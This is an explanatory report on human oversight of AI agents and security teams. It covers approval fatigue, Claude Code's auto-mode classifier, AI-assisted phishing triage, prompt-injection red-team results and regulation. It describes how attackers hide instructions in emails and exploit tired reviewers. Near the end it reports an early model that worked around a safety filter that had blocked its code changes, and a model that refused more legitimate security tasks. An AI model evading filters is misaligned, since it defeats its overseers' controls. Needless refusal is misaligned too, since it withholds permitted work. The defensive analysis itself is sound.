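Review is enough on its own only when someone can undo the damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can edit files inside a project without any check in this mode because a programmer can inspect the changes later and restore the old version. The reviewer should look at the files or logs as well as the agent's summary, since a hijacked agent may leave out the harmful step.

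### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks its user before running most commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had reported 93% earlier that year.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and somebody who never reads them approves 100%. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't agree to everything. (They may reject a plan because they want a different design, though, and not because it is dangerous.)

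A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

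The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful. In addition, Anthropic sells the product that did better. But the gap is so large that neither objection is likely to explain all of it.

### Requests that people can't judge

User approval can fail because users stop reviewing requests or because a request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain a harmful command. All 290 reports describe damage, so they can't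 show how often a user's refusal prevented it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language requests on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

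| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because there were few requests and each described its consequences. The two tests used different people and different actions, so their results are only roughly comparable. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's test were also harmless enough that people might welcome them, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

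Asking fewer questions didn't help by itself. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that were referred to them, yet felt as much in control as the other groups. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unrequested actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

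### When more approval makes a system less safe

A tired reviewer is also something an attacker can exploit. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (number of requests − 25), but never below 0.2

Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious filter that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer produces 44 requests before the malicious one. The reviewer's chance of catching it is then 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A filter that sends only 26% of harmless actions produces 13 requests, so the reviewer is still fully alert when the malicious one arrives.

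In a simulation with 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when this reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and tested no people, so these percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings. Anthropic's testers did become less attentive as requests accumulated, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first.

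### From approving to watching

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to stop approving each action and monitor the agent instead. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

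### More alarms than analysts can read

Security analysts do this kind of monitoring, usually in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network. There is no reliable figure for how many alarms such a team receives. Reported numbers range from a few hundred to more than ten thousand a day, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), and there is no standard way of counting them.

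Two surveys from 2026 give very different figures for how many alerts security teams receive and how long they spend investigating each one. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), the typical organisation received only about 100 alerts a day, but a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, so investigating every alert thoroughly would take about 125 hours of work a day. "Investigate" probably means different things in the two surveys.

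*Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that respondents to a Prophet Security survey left 28% of alarms uninvestigated. 60% of respondents said that an alarm nobody had investigated later became a serious incident, though most of the ignored alarms were presumably false. Prophet Security sells AI tools for investigating alarms, as does Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey.

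*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS, found that reports from ordinary users trigger a response at 77% of the security teams surveyed, and automatic alerts from the central log system do so at 78%. This is a reason not to leave all monitoring to specialists. The insurer's claims handlers, for example, may notice a strange payment request before any detector does.

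### When the AI answers first

AI assistance could reduce the backlog, but it also changes how carefully people check. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this at Microsoft with 167 professional analysts. Each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, while another saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to false ones with plausible explanations.

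| Type of email | Analysts alone | Analysts who saw the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI correct: share caught | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, AI correct: share recognised | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, AI wrong: share wrongly called malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, AI wrong: share missed | 17% | 46% |

The AI made analysts much better at recognising harmless mail. The differences in the first and third rows are small enough to be chance, so analysts didn't simply accept its "malicious" verdicts. But when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, they missed it almost three times as often as analysts working alone. Some of their trust in the AI was reasonable, because Bono had correctly told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. An attacker who gets an email past the AI therefore also weakens the human check.

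Bono concludes that analysts should stop looking at the emails the AI has cleared. This saves a great deal of time. With an AI that finds 80% of malicious emails, analysts found about five times as many per minute of work, mostly because they skipped the cleared ones. The cost is larger than Bono suggests, however. Take 100 malicious emails, of which the AI flags 80 and clears 20:

analysts alone: 0.82 × 80 + 0.83 × 20 ≈ 82 caught

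analysts with AI, checking everything: 0.88 × 80 + 0.54 × 20 ≈ 81 caught

analysts with AI, checking only the flagged emails: 0.88 × 80 ≈ 70 caught

The insurer would have to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra 11 or so missed attacks. It could also use some of that time to check a random sample of the cleared emails.

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but only to a degree. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. In another experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy were less inclined than the general public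 to follow an AI's bad advice. Their training may explain this, but so may the way the academy selects its students.

Letting a language model close alarms before anyone sees them is riskier still. In two-day test runs described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alarms that contained evidence of a real attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue.

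A safer arrangement has the AI collect the evidence and the analyst reach the verdict. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built such an assistant while two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university for 14 months. It looks up each alarm in the systems an analyst would use and adds screenshots so the analyst can check every finding. It can read those systems but not change them, so a failed investigation wastes only time. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. Like a high approval rate, this reuse rate doesn't show whether analysts checked carefully, and nobody measured how many attacks they missed.

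### An invoice with new bank details

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing them must be able to interpret the output, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at every decision.

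An invoice with a new bank account number arrives from the email address of a builder who has worked for the insurer for years, and a claims handler asks the assistant to pay it. The builder may have changed banks, or a criminal may have taken over the builder's mailbox. In a poor design, the assistant asks the handler to approve a payment of £8,400 to the builder without mentioning the new account. The handler approves it because the repair is real and the amount is right.

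A better design would ask for approval less often, and only when the answer matters. Suppose the insurer pays 2,000 invoices a month, and ten have new bank details. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, and at that speed the handler would need 4.4 hours to approve all 2,000. If the software instead pays routine invoices to accounts already on record, up to a fixed amount, the handler can spend 15 minutes on each of the ten changes. Those checks would take 2.5 hours and be far more likely to expose a fraud.

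The handler also needs information that the attacker doesn't control. The request should show the old and new account numbers side by side, with the builder's phone number from the insurer's own records, so that the handler can call the builder to check, as with a suspected deepfake. A confirmation that the assistant passes on doesn't count, because it may come from the same hostile email.

None of this works if the handler has no time to make the call. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skip checks under time pressure, and a handler whose manager counts invoices per hour would be tempted to do the same. The handler also needs the authority to stop the payment without asking a manager, even under an emailed threat that the builder will walk off the job today.

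Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so the software could wait a day before sending the first payment to any new account. If the real builder answers a message or a colleague spots the change during that day, the insurer can cancel the payment.

A handler who sees only ten such cases a month may get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its overseer is to step in. The insurer could occasionally send its handlers fake changes of bank details, which would keep them in practice and show how many they catch.

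### The case for automatic limits

Anthropic has concluded that software should make most routine approvals. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and later for every plan. Its classifier isn't subject to fatigue, and it blocks a dangerous action instead of asking a user who may approve it without checking. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

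Results from real use also favour auto mode, though less clearly than the experiment does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. An attacker can also practise on a classifier that thousands of companies share, and a command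 that gets past it once may work against many of them.

A fixed limit, such as a rule that payments go only to accounts on record, is harder to manipulate than a classifier or a tired employee. But the rule also blocks payments to a builder who really has changed banks, so someone still has to decide on exceptions. Anthropic recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when auto mode is on.

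## What do audits and updates fix, and what do they leave open?

The insurer's payment rule protects its money only if the software applies it and continues to apply it after updates. Someone therefore has to test the assistant, fix any faults they find and test it again.

### Tests, reviews and audits

A red-team test is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Testers might send the insurer's assistant 100 emails containing disguised instructions and see whether any money goes to a new account. Any such payment gives them a working attack, which is hard to dispute and can be replayed by the developers after the repair. If no money moves, the testers know only how the assistant handled those 100 emails.

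A review of controls checks whether the safeguards a company says it has exist and work. The reviewer might pick 50 past changes to policyholders' bank details and check that a second person approved each one. Such a review can find a fault before anyone exploits it. At Chat & Ask AI, checking the database rules would have done so. But reading the settings isn't always enough. Microsoft's rules for confidential emails were switched on, yet Copilot still summarised those emails. To find that fault, a reviewer would have had to label an email confidential, ask Copilot for a summary and see what came back.

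In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result compares a system or a company with a written standard and signs a conclusion. The auditor may also run red-team tests and review controls. The audit's value depends on the standard. If the standard doesn't cover hidden instructions, a company can pass even if its assistant always obeys them.

A company can check its own work extensively without any independent review. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used another of its models, Mythos 5, to check a near-final draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour for misrepresentations, and gave it access to many internal discussions. The review described the section as honest but listed two main shortcomings. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims that it later retracted.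 Anthropic revised the draft and published the review. Few companies publish this much, but Anthropic built the reviewer and wrote its instructions.

### What zero successes prove

Anthropic's browser test gave an attacker ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and with auto mode's filters on, no attempt against Opus 5 succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero. If an attacker can break a share p of all such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance that n randomly chosen scenarios all survive is

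(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A larger p would make a clean result too unlikely to believe. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is roughly

3/n

For n = 129, the limit is 2.3%. If the insurer used the assistant for 1,000 tasks like these scenarios, up to 23 breakable tasks would be consistent with the test result.

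A limit of 0.23%, calculated from all 1,290 attempts, would be right only if the ten attempts at each scenario were independent, and they probably aren't. In Anthropic's computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 hit the same task.

A single failure raises the limit on the failure rate less than one might expect. Opus 4.8 with auto mode on failed in one of the 129 scenarios, so its limit is about 4.7/129, or 3.6%. The test therefore can't show whether the two models differ when the filters are on. Testers would need about 3,000 comparable scenarios with no failures to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

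### Why the limit fails against a new method

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the tested ones. That holds for a factory testing light bulbs from one production line, but attackers can use methods that weren't in the test. A new method may succeed nearly every time, and more trials with the old methods would not reveal it. Meta-SecAlign, for example, stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set but did far worse once attackers adapted.

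Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its own tests only partly avoid this problem. It hand-picked the 129 browser scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what people do in a browser. In its coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. A new model could therefore seem more secure partly because the attacks were developed against older models.

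A clean result may not carry over to another kind of work either. VentureBeat compares results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on the model failed every time across 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. (These figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later test of the same kind, so they are themselves rough.)

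### Six thousand emails and no leak

Opus 4.6 also ran the assistant in a public challenge, where the result at first looks much better. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address, posted the address on a forum popular with programmers, and challenged people to make the agent reveal a file of secrets (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). Fiu's security instructions were 15 lines long. Within three days it had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. By late June there had been 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

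The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.05% for 6,000 attempts. But the emails were far from independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Using the number of people, 2,000, as n instead raises the limit to 0.15%.

Fiu's behaviour also changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The insurer's assistant would get no such warning from one hostile email among hundreds of genuine ones, and it couldn't do its job if it started skipping emails.

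Most attackers sent a single message and gave up. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. He would also have liked to try weaker models. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 resisted good attacks or the attacks were poor. Anthropic's browser test did include a comparison, running Opus 4.8 with and without auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode and only one with it, so the filters must account for much of the low number.

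Willison takes the challenge as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### The EU's security requirement

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". It doesn't mention prompt injection, although the general requirement seems to cover it.

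No company has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A home insurer's claims assistant is probably not on the list, because the insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

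A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could give a company a reason to postpone a redesign that would make its system safer.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Until standards specify what these terms require, two auditors could test the same system and disagree in good faith about whether it complies.

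The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep a plan for monitoring those systems in use, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe, a law firm.

### Reporting incidents in California and New York

American states have so far concentrated on the companies that train the largest models. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

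Few of the incidents in the earlier sections would have to be reported in California. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Most other harm counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and has one of a few listed causes, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe. EchoLeak exposed confidential emails but injured nobody. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but people directed it, and nobody has shown that a model acted on its own.

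An insurer that wants to hear about smaller failures will have to require the supplier, by contract, to report them. The contract could require the supplier to notify the insurer within 72 hours whenever a hidden instruction makes the assistant send data to an outsider, even if no one is harmed.

### What an Illinois auditor must examine

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year. Neither California nor New York requires one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

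The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Under these rules, the developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to critical incidents and handles the risks of using its own models internally. The audit report must describe any significant departures and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

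The auditor gets unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result. It has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit is mainly an independent review of controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack the model, and the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The framework concerns catastrophes, so a developer could pass every year while its model followed hidden instructions in ordinary email. The audit also covers only the developer, so it wouldn't detect that an insurer had given its assistant access to too many claim files.

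However, an audit can find problems that outside testers can't. Sending hostile emails would never have revealed that one person at xAI could change Grok's instructions without a second person's approval. An auditor who asked to see the approval for each recent change might have discovered this.

### What a patch can repair

When a test or an incident exposes an ordinary programming fault, a patch can remove it completely. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install. Such a patch still depends on the supplier. xAI left the encrypted-instruction flaw in Grok open for at least 11 weeks after a warning.

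Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, shows the limits of patching. In early 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's creators about vulnerabilities, which they quickly patched, according to Fortune (2026). But each agent still reads what other agents write, so a hostile instruction in one post can spread to many of them. This risk comes from the network's basic function rather than a single line of code, so removing it would mean stopping agents from reading one another's posts.

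Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak had a similar limit, as SearchLeak showed a year later.

### New filters

A company can add or improve a filter without changing the model behind it. Anthropic measured the effect of doing this in its earlier browser tests, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No filters | Old filters | Improved filters |
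|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved filters let through about four-fifths fewer attacks than the old ones, whichever model they protected. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made no difference in this test, so a company that updated only its model would have been no safer from these attacks. However, the test used Anthropic's own attacker, and others may know tricks that the filters don't catch.

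A filter written in response to one attack can block that attack very effectively but do little against others. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

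### Replacement models

Replacing a model replaces everything it had learned, including its resistance to attack. Suppose the insurer had built its assistant on Claude Sonnet 5 and then switched to Claude Opus 5, which is newer and more capable. The table shows Anthropic's figures for how often attacks succeeded against each model without outside filters.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
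|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Operating a computer, per attempt | 2.25% | 0.54% |
| Writing code, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Using a browser, per attempt | 0.93% | 3.70% |

The switch would have made the assistant safer in two of the tests and less safe in the other two. The difference in coding is small. In the browser test, attacks would have succeeded four times as often, which matters if the assistant opens many links from strangers. Auto mode cut successful browser attacks to zero for both models, so a company with good filters would have noticed less of a difference.

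### Retraining detectors and paying for labels

Retraining can restore much of the accuracy that a detector loses to drift. The audio deepfake detector AASIST recovered most of its lost AUC when Chandra and colleagues retrained it on newer recordings. The test recordings came from the same period as the training recordings, so the result doesn't show how long the gain from one round of retraining lasts. Simulations by Fuhrman and colleagues provide more evidence about performance over time, because regular refitting kept even a simple detector competitive as normal traffic changed.

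Labels are often the expensive part, because somebody has to decide which of the new examples are attacks. If one event in 10,000 on the insurer's network belongs to an attack, as in the earlier example, an analyst who checked randomly chosen events at one minute each would need about 167 hours to find one attack. At an invented wage of £40 an hour, that example would cost about £6,700.

Checking only the events that raised an alarm is far cheaper. If one alarm in 250 is real, the analyst finds an attack about every four hours, for roughly £170. But the detector already catches these attacks. The analyst never sees the ones it misses, so the detector could learn that such events are harmless. The insurer could spend part of its budget on checking a random sample of traffic that raised no alarm. It could also add attacks from its own red-team tests, which come with the right label at no extra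 cost.

### Google's cycle for Workspace

Google avoids much of the labelling problem by making its own examples. According to Gavish, the company updates the defences around Gemini in Workspace, its email and office software, using attacks from its own human testers, programs that generate and improve attacks automatically, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know it, and assign it to the responsible team.

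The quickest response is to change a fixed rule. If an attack sends data out through a certain kind of web address, Google can block those addresses by editing a setting, without retraining anything. Other rules can make the assistant ask the user before it acts or prevent it from using certain tools one after the other.

A rule like this stops one version of the attack, so Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variants, which it splits into training and test sets. Google retrains its detectors on the training set. It also uses new examples to revise the instructions of language models that act as filters and to train Gemini itself. Finally, it simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with the updated defence on and then off to measure how much that update contributes.

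Gavish writes that the process has made attacks on Gemini succeed less often, but gives no success rates. The test set is also limited to new variants of attacks that Google already knows, and Zaro's experiment with network detectors showed that such a test can predict little about new families of attack. Google's outside researchers are the most valuable part of the cycle because they can bring in attacks that aren't variants of anything in the catalogue.

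### Why every update needs a new test

An update can break something that worked before, even if it changes only the software around the model. In July 2025, a code update of this kind caused Grok to make antisemitic posts.

Safety measures can also have side effects. Some of Anthropic's safeguards pass requests from Opus 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Testing the model and the safeguards separately would not have revealed this. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall, since Opus 4.8 can do less damage.

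A filter's false alarms can also cause trouble. While Anthropic was trying out an early version of Opus 5 internally, a filter for proposed code changes wrongly blocked the model's work. The model ran the filter on its own copy, narrowed down which part of the text had triggered it, and worked around it. Attempts to get past filters or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. But a company that makes a filter stricter should check how its agent responds to false alarms, as well as how many attacks the filter stops.

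Retesting has to include ordinary work, because a model can become safer by refusing more requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious programming requests, slightly more than Opus 4.8, which refused 89.4%. But Sonnet 5 also completed fewer legitimate security tasks, such as checking a website for weaknesses. It completed 91.6% of them, while Opus 4.8 completed 99.8%.

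A short test can easily miss a decline. Suppose an update raises the share of scenarios that an attacker can break from 0.2% to 1%. The chance that a test with 129 scenarios still finds nothing is

0.99¹²⁹ ≈ 27%

so more than a quarter of the time, the insurer would see another clean result and conclude that nothing had changed. The old result doesn't help, because it describes a system that no longer exists.

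Tests can also become less useful over time. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results showed little difference between versions. Replaying old attacks is still useful for checking whether an update has reintroduced a vulnerability, but each round of testing also needs attacks that the developers haven't seen.

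California's law requires a new public report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version of a large model, but the company defines in its own framework which changes are substantial. A new filter or reworded standing instructions may not require a new report. The insurer could ask its supplier for notice of every change, test each new version on its own emails and claim files, and keep using the old one until the new one passes.
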